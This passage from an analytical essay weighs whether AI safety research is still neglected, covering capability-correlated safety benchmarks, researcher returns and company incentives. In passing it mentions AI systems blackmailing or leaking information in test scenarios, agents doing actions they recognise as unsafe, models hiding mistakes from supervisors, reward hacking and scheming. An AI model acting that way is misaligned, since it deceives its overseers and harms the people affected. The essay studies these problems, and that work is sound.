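| MT-Bench | Holds conversations that people would like | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5% |
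| Human jailbreaks | Resists written tricks for getting round its rules | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to general capability. Small choices of measurement can make the difference. A well-calibrated weather forecaster is one who, when she gives a 70% chance of rain, sees rain on 70% of those days. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which can be split into two parts:

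Brier score = calibration error + refinement

The Brier score's refinement term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so the score can improve even if the model's confidence is no better calibrated. For language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

Ren and colleagues suggested three reasons why the safety label spreads. Work by a well-known safety team may count as safety research because of who did it, companies want to look responsible, and grant applicants have a reason to describe their work in terms that funders like. Google DeepMind, for instance, reported results on part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only as a comparison and it mostly tracked capability.

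Ren and colleagues' results cast more doubt on some of the papers Silva and Oduro counted than on others. Ren and colleagues didn't examine interpretability, the largest topic, because it had no well-established benchmarks. Scores on the jailbreak tests common in red-teaming had low or negative correlations with capability, so a larger model wouldn't by itself improve them. The criticism applies most clearly to alignment training when researchers judge it by whether people like a model's answers. Even there, a high correlation across models doesn't show that a particular technique is useless. If researchers apply a technique to one fixed model and the model becomes more truthful, the improvement can't have come from using a bigger model. Ren and colleagues accept this but think researchers soon abandon such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular.

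### What later studies of benchmarks found

A larger study supports part of the criticism. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Benchmarks for the same kind of safety often ranked models differently, though they should produce similar rankings if they measure the same thing. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to one another. This relationship was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models tended to do worse on those benchmarks.

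One of their examples is BBQ, a widely used test of bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify who is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

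The exceptions were tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of whether they refuse harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, as we would expect if both tests measure how cautious a model is. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks scored by a language model resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same concept did. They caution that weak agreement may reflect the many meanings of a word like "bias" rather than bad tests.

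Tests of agents have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) compared up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. One of these, R-Judge, asks models to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The standard score gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record, so it can reward models for labelling records unsafe indiscriminately.

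Wang and colleagues also found that one of the smallest models, Llama-3.1-8B, had the best score among 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The same model was the worst at recognising safe records on R-Judge. AgentHarm's main score doesn't separate refusal from failure, so a weak model can look safe when it attempts a harmful task but isn't capable enough to complete it. This is the reverse of safetywashing, in which a company can get a better safety score by making its model more capable.

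*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that improvements in safety and capability are only partly correlated, and that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general improvements would predict. A newcomer can therefore still improve safety in ways that larger models alone won't, but a rising benchmark score is poor evidence that anyone has already done so.

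### Theory and current models

A different worry among some people in the safety community is that useful work on current models will absorb the field. As models improve, companies hire more safety researchers to make their products behave. This work is interesting and increasingly important, so people can take it up with the best intentions. But it may leave fewer people to study questions that don't arise with today's products, such as whether a system that accepts correction now would still accept it if it became far more capable than its operators. Researchers also rely more and more on AI assistants. Problems that the assistants handle badly may seem slow and unrewarding, and researchers may avoid them for that reason.

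Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, but the number of agent foundations papers barely changed. Practical work seems to have grown without replacing theory, at least at conferences. In absolute terms, theory is about as neglected as it was in 2020. We don't know how many people would have gone into theory if companies hadn't offered them other work. Tracking the careers of people who published on agent foundations around 2020 would give a better estimate.

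Defenders of practical work can reply that current models are now the right thing to study. In 2016 nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, so researchers had to reason about imaginary systems. Now they can experiment on systems that write software and carry out long tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reviews several benchmarks in which agents recognised an action as unsafe and then did it anyway. Researchers could have imagined this failure in advance, but they needed capable agents to find out whether it happens and what reduces it.

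Ren and colleagues make a stronger version of this case. They call alignment theory a "counterproductive" guide for machine learning research, because long verbal arguments about what matters for safety often turn out to be wrong. For example, one could argue that a very intelligent system won't fall for crude tricks, so resistance to attack will come with capability, or just as plausibly that attackers will improve as fast as defenders. When they measured how resistance relates to capability, scores on older tests that use altered or specially chosen text mostly correlated closely with capability, while scores on jailbreak tests didn't.

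Practical work can still miss the risks that matter most. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for known risks with prepared triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 searched for new examples of risks that people already understood, and only 2 were designed to be able to reveal unforeseen risks. If experiments on current models are to replace theory for anticipating risks, more of them will have to look for risks that nobody has yet identified.

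The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Ren and colleagues also advise researchers to focus on flaws that will remain or get worse in future models, and to leave alone those that larger models will probably fix. Many people first turned to theory because of that same concern with future systems. By this standard, research on why more capable models flatter their users more addresses a problem that may grow, while chatbots' tendency to repeat popular misconceptions will probably shrink anyway. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues gave 21 models fictional scenarios in which the models could resort to blackmail or leak information, those with better scores on knowledge tests tended to behave worse.

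### Harm that safety research leaves out

Silva and Oduro make the opposite criticism, that the field's focus on future catastrophes leaves out present harm. Only 246 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 11.3%, mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 77.8% of ethics papers. The share was about the same in 2020–22 and 2023–25. Eight safety papers mention race, six of them only in passing, and none names Black communities.

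This is partly a matter of definition, because Silva and Oduro usually classed research on social bias as ethics. They therefore also looked at the language of all 254 papers that focused on race, whichever class they were in. Only three described racial harm in terms of safety. The rest included papers showing that measures to make models safer had themselves done harm. For instance, filters for toxic language can treat speakers of African American English unfairly, but the researchers who documented this presented it as bias.

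Silva and Oduro draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he stood for all of humanity. They argue that whether people call a harm a catastrophe or a bias depends on who suffers it rather than on how severe it is. They point out that most leading AI companies' safety policies require action when a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or could escape control, but not when it discriminates on a large scale. The exceptions are NVIDIA and Cohere, whose policies cover discrimination.

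One objection is that extinction would kill everyone, including the people AI harms now. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, making roughly this point. It is a good reason to take extinction seriously even if it is unlikely. But it is not a reason for a field called safety to leave out serious harm that is already happening, just as the danger of nuclear war is not a reason to leave road accidents out of public safety.

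Safety research doesn't seem to have displaced research on present harms. Ethics papers at the ten conferences rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 to 69. But safety's much faster growth did little to help race-focused research, since 55% of all race-focused papers appeared at three small ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of the papers. Yu and colleagues also note that research on unequal harm to vulnerable groups rarely influences safety benchmarks. And if BBQ accuracy mostly measures reasoning, a company that reports no other bias results may know little about whether its model is fair.

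The two kinds of work can support each other. Critch scored fairness at 6 and accountability at 8 for preventing extinction, compared with 1 for preference learning. He reasoned that a government can more easily require something of AI companies once researchers have shown it is possible. If researchers show how to hold a company responsible for a discriminatory hiring system, regulators may later use similar methods to hold it responsible for a much more dangerous system.

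### Judging each area separately

How far the third premise holds therefore depends on what the newcomer would work on. Far fewer people study scheming than look for new jailbreaks. Another interpretability paper would add 0.13% to the 761 that Silva and Oduro counted, while another paper on scheming would add 7% to the 14 they counted. If the two topics were equally important and tractable, and returns were logarithmic, the paper on scheming would be worth about 54 times as much.

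The true ratio is probably much lower, because some interpretability research helps to detect scheming and much research on scheming appears outside conferences. But even if ten papers on scheming existed elsewhere for every one counted, and the count of interpretability papers were complete, the ratio would still be about five. Applying the growth of the whole field to every topic would therefore undervalue further work on scheming and overvalue further work on jailbreaks.

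## How the value of one more researcher falls as a field grows

The estimate that a new paper on scheming could be worth 54 times as much as one on interpretability assumed logarithmic returns. The fourth premise needs only the weaker claim that further work on a problem is worth less the more work has already been done on it, which is a mainstream view of research. How far the value falls depends on the curve that relates the amount of work to the good it does, and it varies widely among plausible curves.

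### Why returns might be logarithmic

In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt, who worked out the quantitative version of the framework for comparing problems, gave one reason why an extra researcher adds less as a field grows. He considers a problem that yields nothing until people have done enough work to solve it completely. Nobody knows how much work that will take, even to the nearest factor of ten.

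A village digging for water has a problem of this kind. Suppose the water is between 1 and 1,000 metres down, and is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 metres as between 10 and 100 or between 100 and 1,000. If *x* is the shallowest possible depth and *y* the deepest, the chance of finding water by depth *z* is

ln(*z* ÷ *x*) ÷ ln(*y* ÷ *x*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of the depth adds about 10 percentage points, wherever it starts. The chance that one particular metre reaches the water is roughly

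1 ÷ (*z* × ln(*y* ÷ *x*))

which is 1.4% at 10 metres and 0.14% at 100. If we replace metres with researchers and the chance of success with value, the total value of *N* researchers is *k* ln *N*, and one more adds about *k*/*N*. The constant *k* depends on how much is at stake and how much the work can help.

Those percentages apply before anyone starts digging. A village that has already dug 10 dry metres knows that the water is deeper, which raises the chance of finding it in the next metre to 2.2%. After 100 dry metres the chance is 0.43%, a fivefold fall instead of a tenfold one. Nobody has solved alignment, so this may be the better comparison. But the slower fall depends on knowing that the water can't be deeper than 1,000 metres. Cotton-Barratt also tried a distribution with no upper limit on difficulty, under which the chance falls tenfold even after allowing for the failure so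 far. Failure is also some evidence that a problem has no solution.

A research field usually works on many problems at once. Cotton-Barratt argues that returns should still be roughly logarithmic if the problems vary enormously in difficulty, the harder ones aren't systematically more valuable, and no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. For example, a field might have ten problems that take 1 person-year each, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100. The first group takes 10 person-years in total, the second 100 and the third 1,000, but each group brings the same benefit.

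In that example researchers solve the easiest problems first. If they can't tell which are easy and work on everything at once, the value of further work falls more slowly. Cotton-Barratt modelled this with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. Doubling the work from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the value of a further unit by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. He doubts the difference matters much in practice, because the slower fall comes from researchers concentrating on fewer and fewer unsolved problems, while real fields tend to find new questions as they grow.

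The most doubtful assumption for AI safety is that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If most of the value lies in one reliable method for supervising systems more capable than people, logarithmic returns could still describe what we should expect in advance, but the field might achieve little for years and then a great deal at once.

### How much the curve matters

McAleese counted the equivalent of about 400 people working full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. If returns are logarithmic, a newcomer in 2025 adds about 36% as much as a newcomer did in 2022 (400 ÷ 1,100).

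The value of one more researcher falls more slowly under a power curve. Total value is *kN*<sup>*a*</sup>, with *a* between 0 and 1, and the value of one more person is proportional to *N*<sup>*a*−1</sup>. When *a* is 0.5, a field must quadruple before the value of a newcomer halves, and the newcomer in 2025 adds 60% of the earlier amount.

Returns may also rise before they fall, which gives an S-shaped curve. The first people in a field spend much of their time building tools and working out what the questions are, so the hundredth may achieve more than the tenth. One simple curve of this kind is

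total value = *kN*² ÷ (*N*² + *M*²)

where *M* is the number of people at which the field achieves half of what it ever could. The table gives the value of one more person or paper as a percentage of its earlier value:

| Curve | 400 → 1,100 people | 34 → 1,282 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 36% | 3% |
| Power, *a* = 0.5 | 60% | 16% |
| S-shaped, *M* = 500 people | 22% | – |
| S-shaped, *M* = 5,000 people | 253% | – |

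The last column uses Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers at ten conferences in 2020 and 2025. The opportunity looks almost exhausted in this column mainly because the conferences had published so few safety papers by 2020, when much safety research appeared elsewhere. If another 300 comparable pieces of work came out elsewhere in each of those years, the logarithmic figure would be 21% instead of 3%.

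The headcount has the same weakness to a lesser degree. If returns are logarithmic, a new technical researcher in 2025 adds 48% as much value as one in 2022 using McAleese's original count for 2022, and 62% as much using his revised count. The estimated fall to 36% for the whole field is therefore probably too steep.

Returns in a young field may follow a square-root law (*a* = 0.5) rather than a logarithmic one. In 1978 Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher of science, observed that first-rate discoveries came at a steady rate while the resources for research grew exponentially, and inferred that returns were logarithmic. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested this on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of people in each field. The logarithmic pattern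 held except in the early phases, where the square-root law seemed to fit better. Gros, in *Pushing the Complexity Barrier*, also limits his claim of diminishing returns to established fields.

This favours the 60% figure over the 36% one if AI safety is still in its early phase. But the number of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress. Wagner-Döbler found constant or even increasing returns when he looked at the output of new formulas and theorems instead.

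### What could keep the value up

If returns are logarithmic, the value of one more researcher falls by 17% a year at McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year for technical researchers, since 1 ÷ 1.21 is about 0.83. If *a* is 0.5, it falls by 9% a year. To offset this fall, *k* would have to grow by 21% a year in the first case and 10% in the second.

The constant *k* could rise because severe harm comes to look nearer or more likely. The median estimate of extinction risk in AI Impacts' surveys may have doubled between 2023 and 2024. If the risk itself doubled, and safety work can still remove the same share of it, then *k* doubled too. With the field nearly three times as large, a newcomer in 2025 would add 73% as much value as one in 2022 if returns are logarithmic, and 121% as much if *a* is 0.5.

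A rising *k* can't offset the field's growth for long. One doubling of *k* offsets less than four years of growth at 21%, and a risk that starts at 5% reaches 80% after four doublings and can't double again. Some people also raise their estimate of the risk because safety research has disappointed them. They think the risk is larger but that research can remove a smaller share of it, so *k* may not have risen at all.

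A better understanding of the risks could raise *k* even if the risks stayed the same size, because researchers would waste less effort on guesswork. Nobody has measured this effect, but it is probably one of the strongest reasons to doubt that the value of a newcomer has fallen as far as one would expect from the headcount. *k* would also rise if colleagues were more willing to use the results.

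### Evidence from other fields

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known study of falling returns in research. It divides a field's rate of progress by its effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Less able researchers usually earn less, so they count for less.

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. The most conservative way of counting the industry's research spending puts the increase at eightfold. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity per researcher has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. It has also fallen in most of the crops and medical fields studied, though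 one of the two measures for cotton improved.

These are averages over everyone in a field, so they don't show what the last researcher added. They also depend on the unit of progress. Bloom and colleagues count each doubling of the transistors on a chip as the same amount of progress. By that measure, chips fit logarithmic returns well, since exponentially growing effort has produced doublings at a steady rate. But the number of transistors grew about three-million-fold over the period while effort grew 18-fold, so returns measured in transistors increased enormously.

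The natural way to measure the value of AI safety research is by how much it reduces the chance of catastrophe. If each advance halves the risk that remains, the first might reduce it from 10% to 5% and the second only from 5% to 2.5%. The value of further research would then fall even if researchers kept producing advances at the same rate.

Chips also show why a large fall in research productivity is not by itself a reason to leave a field. Research productivity fell by about 0.2% for each 1% improvement in chips, compared with more than 3% for each 1% improvement in the economy's productivity. Productivity in chip research fell quickly because so many people joined, and Bloom and colleagues think they joined because demand for better chips was growing so fast, or in other words because *k* was rising. Bloom and colleagues also found that productivity in two categories of cancer research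 rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it declined, which may be an example of an S-shaped curve.

Researchers disagree about how much of this decline comes from ideas getting harder to find. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) objects that the study assumes, without evidence from its own data, that doubling the number of researchers at a given moment doubles the output of ideas. If extra researchers mostly repeat one another's work, progress could stay flat as a field grows even if ideas are no harder to find.

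Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, studied 45 years of patents by American firms and reached a different conclusion. Patents per unit of research have risen, while the part of firms' growth that patents don't explain has declined. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, but the distinction between ideas and growth matters for safety. Researchers could keep producing as many findings while each one does less to make AI systems safe, or produce fewer findings that each do more.

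### Duplication

Economists who model growth call it "stepping on toes" when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives what it calls a conservative estimate that a hundred times as much research effort in one year would make research only about thirty times as fast. This corresponds to a power curve with an exponent *a* of 0.75. If the same were true of safety, growth from 400 people to 1,100 would have made research about 2.1 times as fast, and duplication alone would have reduced the value of one more researcher to 78% of what it was.

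The same work cites Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of this apparent duplication is really a decline in average ability, because the most able people tend to enter research first. If that halves the gap between 0.75 and 1, a newcomer as able as the early researchers would keep about 88% of the value.

Nobody has measured this exponent for AI safety, and growth economists don't agree on it for research in general. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a model of how AI affects research and development, assumes that each firm's rate of discovery falls as more firms do research, but never fast enough to reduce the total rate. Bloom and colleagues expect less duplication when a field grows gradually than when it doubles in a year. They also mention that researchers might help each other so much that the exponent is above 1.

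A newcomer may avoid months of duplicated work by asking other teams what they are working on or by reading the literature outside the safety community. But coordination can't restore the value of an additional researcher if it has fallen because the easy problems are already solved.

Large fields may also make new ideas harder to notice. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that large numbers of new papers tend to entrench a field's central ideas instead of replacing them. If safety follows this pattern, a new approach that contradicts the standard ones may have been easier to notice among 34 papers than among 1,282. But large fields also tend to be old, and Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplementary information that the passage of time could explain both the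 number of papers and the concentration of citations.

### Scarce mentors and managers

Dividing what a whole field has achieved by the number of people in it gives an average, which can overstate what a newcomer will achieve. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* uses this method for AI safety. It assumes that the community has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2% and has between 300 and 10,000 members. After allowing for salaries and the length of careers, it estimates that reducing the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point costs between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion.

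These figures are averages, and a newcomer contributes less than the average on either of the simple curves. On a power curve, the marginal value is *a* times the average, so it is half the average when *a* is 0.5. On a logarithmic curve that starts from the first person, it is the average divided by ln *N*. For a field of 1,100 people, that is about a seventh of the average, so the next hundredth of a percentage point would cost about seven times as much as the average one. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* offers the partial defence that a selective programme like MATS probably picks people who will achieve more than the average member of the field.

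The reasoning so far assumes that researchers are interchangeable. Suppose a field has 100 mentors, each able to supervise five junior researchers, and 700 juniors who need supervision. Two hundred juniors then have no supervisor. Another junior would add almost nothing, while another mentor would make five more juniors productive. The field's average value per researcher is the same whether a junior or a mentor is considering joining, so it can't help either of them decide.

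AI safety research fellowships may train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Organisations still struggle to hire researchers who can supervise others. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that the shortage of experienced staff leads them to choose people who can already work with little supervision. That makes it harder for new graduates to get the experience employers want. Research managers seem especially scarce, although a good one need not be an outstanding researcher.

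There are similar shortages outside research. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety. They distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he says they often leave promising opportunities unfunded because they lack time to assess them. One more capable grantmaker could therefore get several research teams funded. Openings for operations staff can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of them suitable, and an organisation without a good head of operations may be unable to take on more researchers.

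Most of this evidence comes from a few organisations and from people who recruit for the field. Employers often say that good candidates are scarce, but some may want a combination of experience and commitment that hardly anyone has. Even so, the 36% figure doesn't apply equally to everyone. An experienced manager may be worth more to the field now than in 2022, because there are many more juniors to manage. The value of another junior may have fallen well below 36%, at least until some of today's juniors can supervise others.

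### The size of the field when the work matters

So far *N* has been the number of people in the field today. But if someone doesn't do a piece of research now, somebody else may do it later. Cotton-Barratt points out that we therefore need to know how much further ahead an extra contribution now will put the field at each future date. For a method that people need by 2030, the relevant quantity is all the work researchers will have done on it by then.

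If safety had always grown by 21% a year, the field would have done about 6,300 person-years of work by the end of 2025. The table shows what might happen over the next five years. The last column compares the value of an extra person-year with what it would have been if everyone else had stopped work at the end of 2025, assuming logarithmic returns:

| Growth, 2026–2030 | Total work by end of 2030 | Value of an extra person-year |
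|---|---|---|
| None | 11,800 person-years | 54% |
| 21% a year | 16,400 person-years | 39% |
| 45% a year | 25,500 person-years | 25% |

The fastest growth case could happen. If 2,000 people complete fellowships in a year and a quarter of them take full-time jobs in safety, a field of 1,100 grows by 45%. MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but the share may be lower for other programmes, and some people attend more than one.

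If only the total amount of work done by 2030 matters, a person-year in 2026 adds as much to that total as one in 2022. Someone who correctly predicted in 2022 how much the field would grow therefore has no reason to think that joining is worth less now. Only people who expected less growth have reason to lower their estimate. The 36% figure is more relevant to work with an immediate use, such as testing this year's models, which can't benefit from discoveries made in 2030.

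We also don't know when people will need the results. If the end of 2026 and the end of 2035 are equally likely, and the field keeps growing at 21% a year, it will have done about 7,700 person-years of work by the first date and 42,600 by the second. An extra person-year this year does much more good in the early case, which accounts for about 85% of the expected value of that extra work. So even someone who expects a crowded field in the 2030s should give extra weight to the chance that the results are needed sooner.

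AI systems could eventually make the total amount of safety research far larger than the number of human researchers suggests. If they multiply that total a hundredfold before people need the results, logarithmic returns would cut the value of a person-year of research today by a factor of a hundred. That would require AI systems to be good substitutes for human researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that research also needs physical experiments, which extra thinking can't simply replace. People would also need to be able to trust safety research done by the kind of system it is meant to make safe.

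### If everyone acts on the forecast

A forecast that a field will become crowded can prevent the crowding. Suppose that joining AI safety is better than the alternatives as long as the field has fewer than 5,000 people. The field has 1,100 people, another 10,000 are considering joining, and a respected forecaster announces that all of them will. Each of the 10,000 then expects a field of 11,100 and chooses another career. The field stays at 1,100, and many of those who stayed away should have joined.

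If the forecaster had announced that nobody would join, all 10,000 might have joined, and she would have been wrong again. A forecast that people believe can only be right if it is close to 5,000. At that size, joining is about as good as the alternatives, so 3,900 people can join and 6,100 can stay away without anyone regretting the decision, though the forecast doesn't determine who should join.

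People can coordinate to some extent on who joins a field. An experienced manager with no other pressing opportunity should join before a recent graduate who would be just as useful in pandemic prevention. People also decide at different times, so those who decide later can check how many have already joined. This works less well when training takes years, because many people may respond to the same shortage and finish training after it has ended.

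Donors face a similar problem. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* warns that funders who judge a project by what other funders would do can end up in a game of chicken, each holding back in the hope that another will pay. A project they all consider excellent may then get no money.

One person choosing a career barely affects the size of the field, so they can reasonably take a forecast of its size as given. A career adviser with thousands of readers can't, because the advice may change how many people join. The adviser would do better to estimate how many more managers, grantmakers and junior researchers the field could use than to announce that it is full.

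## Safety work that companies would do anyway

The value of a newcomer's work also depends on how much of it companies would have done themselves. That largely determines *d*, the displaced share in the formula (1 − *d*) × *m*, where *m* is the work's value if nobody else cuts back.

### Shah's case in 2019

In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Rohin Shah made an early case for expecting a high *d*. He estimated a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by acting against humanity, assuming the AI safety field had just vanished. The field's existing results would remain, as would conscientious AI researchers it had never influenced, who Shah thought would notice and correct failures.

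Shah's main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually. Systems would then fail in lesser ways before they could cause extinction, and researchers would learn from those failures. He gave fairness as an example. Once someone noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, a great deal of research on the problem followed. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah considered reasonable because the benefits outweighed the harm.

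He also expected companies to be careful out of self-interest, because a company that causes human extinction destroys itself, whereas a country can gain from being able to destroy its rival. Racing a little faster would bring slightly more power and slightly more risk of extinction, which he thought was a bad trade for everyone in the race.

All this depends on conditions that may not hold. Shah put the chance of disaster at about 70% if AI went from below human level to far beyond it within a week, though he trusted that number even less than his others. He also assumed that dangerous deception would show up early. He thought extinction would almost certainly involve an AI system deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had first caught a system doing so in a less harmful case.

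Shah's critics most doubt the condition that researchers will fix the cause of a failure instead of patching the symptom. Suppose a system hides its mistakes from its supervisors, and its developer retrains it on the mistakes they caught. The system may learn to be honest or to hide mistakes better, and the next tests could look the same either way. Shah knew of this objection and said he couldn't tell why his intuitions differed from his critics'. He thought they would point to the habit of adding computing power until something seems to work. His interviewers also raised the worry that competition would push companies to release more powerful systems despite known failures. Shah said historical studies of how people handled other new technologies could change his mind.

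Even someone who accepts the 90% figure can still think further safety work is very valuable. Paul Christiano, whom AI Impacts interviewed for the same series, thought that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and that concerted effort could halve that loss. The economist Robin Hanson was more sceptical. He thought perhaps a hundred people should work on the problem and the rest of the money should be saved for later, because effort achieves more once there is a concrete design to work on. Researchers now have very capable systems to study, so that reason for waiting is now much weaker.

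### Shah's position in 2025

Shah now leads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, at Google DeepMind. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025, he still considered catastrophic misalignment plausible but not the default. He argued that companies use reinforcement learning on tasks that last a week at most, so a model that learns to cheat will probably learn to seek reward within that week. Taking over the world would require much longer-term goals. He conceded that short-term cheating might generalise to such goals. Current models' good behaviour did little to reassure him, because they aren't yet capable enough to pose the problems that first worried him.

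His description of companies has changed more. In 2019 he spoke of researchers who fix the problems they notice. By 2025 he was advising outsiders to think of companies as "apathetic", although he believes that they do care. DeepMind's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as answering quickly and working in many languages, and a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly interfere with any of the others. His team knows of many safety improvements but can therefore make only a few at a time. It needs people to implement obvious measures more than it needs people with new ideas.

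When a company has more useful safety measures than it can introduce, outside work doesn't simply displace its own. Suppose its safety team has a list of fifty useful measures and can introduce five a year. If an outsider works out how to do the sixth, the team saves some time and can go on to the seventh, so the company does no less for safety. But the outsider's method may go unused for years, because the company already had more methods than it could use.

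Shah's account of jailbreaks shows how much the value of outside safety work depends on timing. According to Shah, DeepMind at first didn't try to stop jailbreaks, because its models weren't capable enough for misuse to be a concern. Outside researchers kept finding new ones, and some concluded that companies were unable to stop them. DeepMind now works on defences and would gladly use outside research on them. But someone who starts that research today may duplicate the work of DeepMind's own staff, which was not a risk before the company began working on defences.

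Other evidence from DeepMind suggests that concern inside companies can grow without any effort by outsiders. The company used to ask its researchers what had changed their minds about safety. With perhaps one exception, they named an improvement in what AI could do, such as GPT-4.

### Two equilibria

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (September 2026) is a post that gives the fullest argument that companies' own efforts cancel out much of the effect of outside work. It describes two equilibria, or levels to which safety effort tends to return after someone changes it.

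Companies have commercial reasons to do some safety work, because it protects their brand and helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation. A company will therefore spend money on safety until another dollar spent on it would bring no more commercial benefit than a dollar spent on capabilities. Suppose this leads a company to want 100 red-teaming exercises a year. If a charity pays for 30 of them, the company pays for only 70, and the total is still 100. Each exercise the charity funds replaces one the company would have funded, so *d* is 1. The total rises only if the charity pays for more than 100. The same reasoning applies to someone who takes a job training a company's models to refuse harmful requests, since the company would otherwise have hired somebody else.

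This step is sound when outsiders supply a finished product that the company would have bought, but weaker when they supply a better tool. If the charity instead invents a way to run each exercise at half the price, the company may want 150. And a company can only withdraw work that it was going to do, so *d* is 1 only if its managers have correctly judged how much safety is in their own interest.

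Another claim is that such work frees money for capabilities. A company that pays for 30 fewer exercises can spend the savings on building more powerful systems faster, and if the outside work is public, every company that uses it saves money. The equilibrium post treats this harm as minor because safety budgets are small. If a company spends $10 billion a year on research, saving $10 million could increase its other research by at most 0.1%. The saving could even be a benefit if the company uses its money for the good of humanity.

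In the other equilibrium, awareness of risk determines how much effort goes into safety. When an AI system does something alarming, companies, governments and the public worry more and put more effort into safety. Alarming events then become rarer, worry fades and effort falls again. The author compares this to a thermostat. Effort settles at a level that looks adequate given the warning signs people have seen. That level may be far too low, for example if a system behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave.

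The same thing can happen at a dangerous road junction. If volunteers direct traffic and cut crashes from ten a year to two, the council may never build the roundabout that would have prevented all of them. The volunteers did something the council would not have done, so the commercial argument doesn't apply to them. But their work still achieves less than it seems to, because it prevented the crashes that would have prompted the council to act.

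### Could such work be harmful?

The post's most contested claim is that safety work on current systems may be "a bit harmful". The author reasons that warning signs are useful now because AI systems can't yet take over the world. Later, systems may be able to take over unless companies take precautions, and eventually no precaution will stop a system that tries to. If alignment will probably be inadequate by then, the best hope may be a frightening but survivable incident soon that leads governments to agree on a treaty. Work that makes current systems behave better could prevent that incident. The author calls the harm slight because smaller incidents might prompt companies to do the same safety work anyway. On this reasoning, companies should delay using control techniques, though the author doesn't know how long these take to introduce or when companies should start.

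Too much has to go right for this to be a good reason to avoid safety work. The incident must be large enough to make governments act but small enough to survive, and governments must respond well. Suppose that leaving out a safety measure raises the chance of a treaty by 1 percentage point, and that a treaty would lower the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points. The expected reduction in risk is 0.05 percentage points. If leaving out the measure also adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, because systems become able to take over before anyone realises it, the loss is twice the gain. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the author accepts that we may be very unsure whether a given system could take over.

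Large warnings also don't reliably produce lasting action. Carl Shulman pointed out that Covid-19 had not ended the neglect of the very worst pandemics, which is evidence against a strong thermostat effect. The author replies that well-funded advocates with plans ready before Covid might have achieved much more. That is a good argument for preparing policies in advance, but it doesn't show that we should want more accidents.

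The argument also exempts a good deal of work:

- ambitious alignment research that would help only with much more capable systems
- research on how countries could verify that others are keeping to a treaty
- advocacy for policies to reduce the risk of extinction
- control research that stays secret until companies need it

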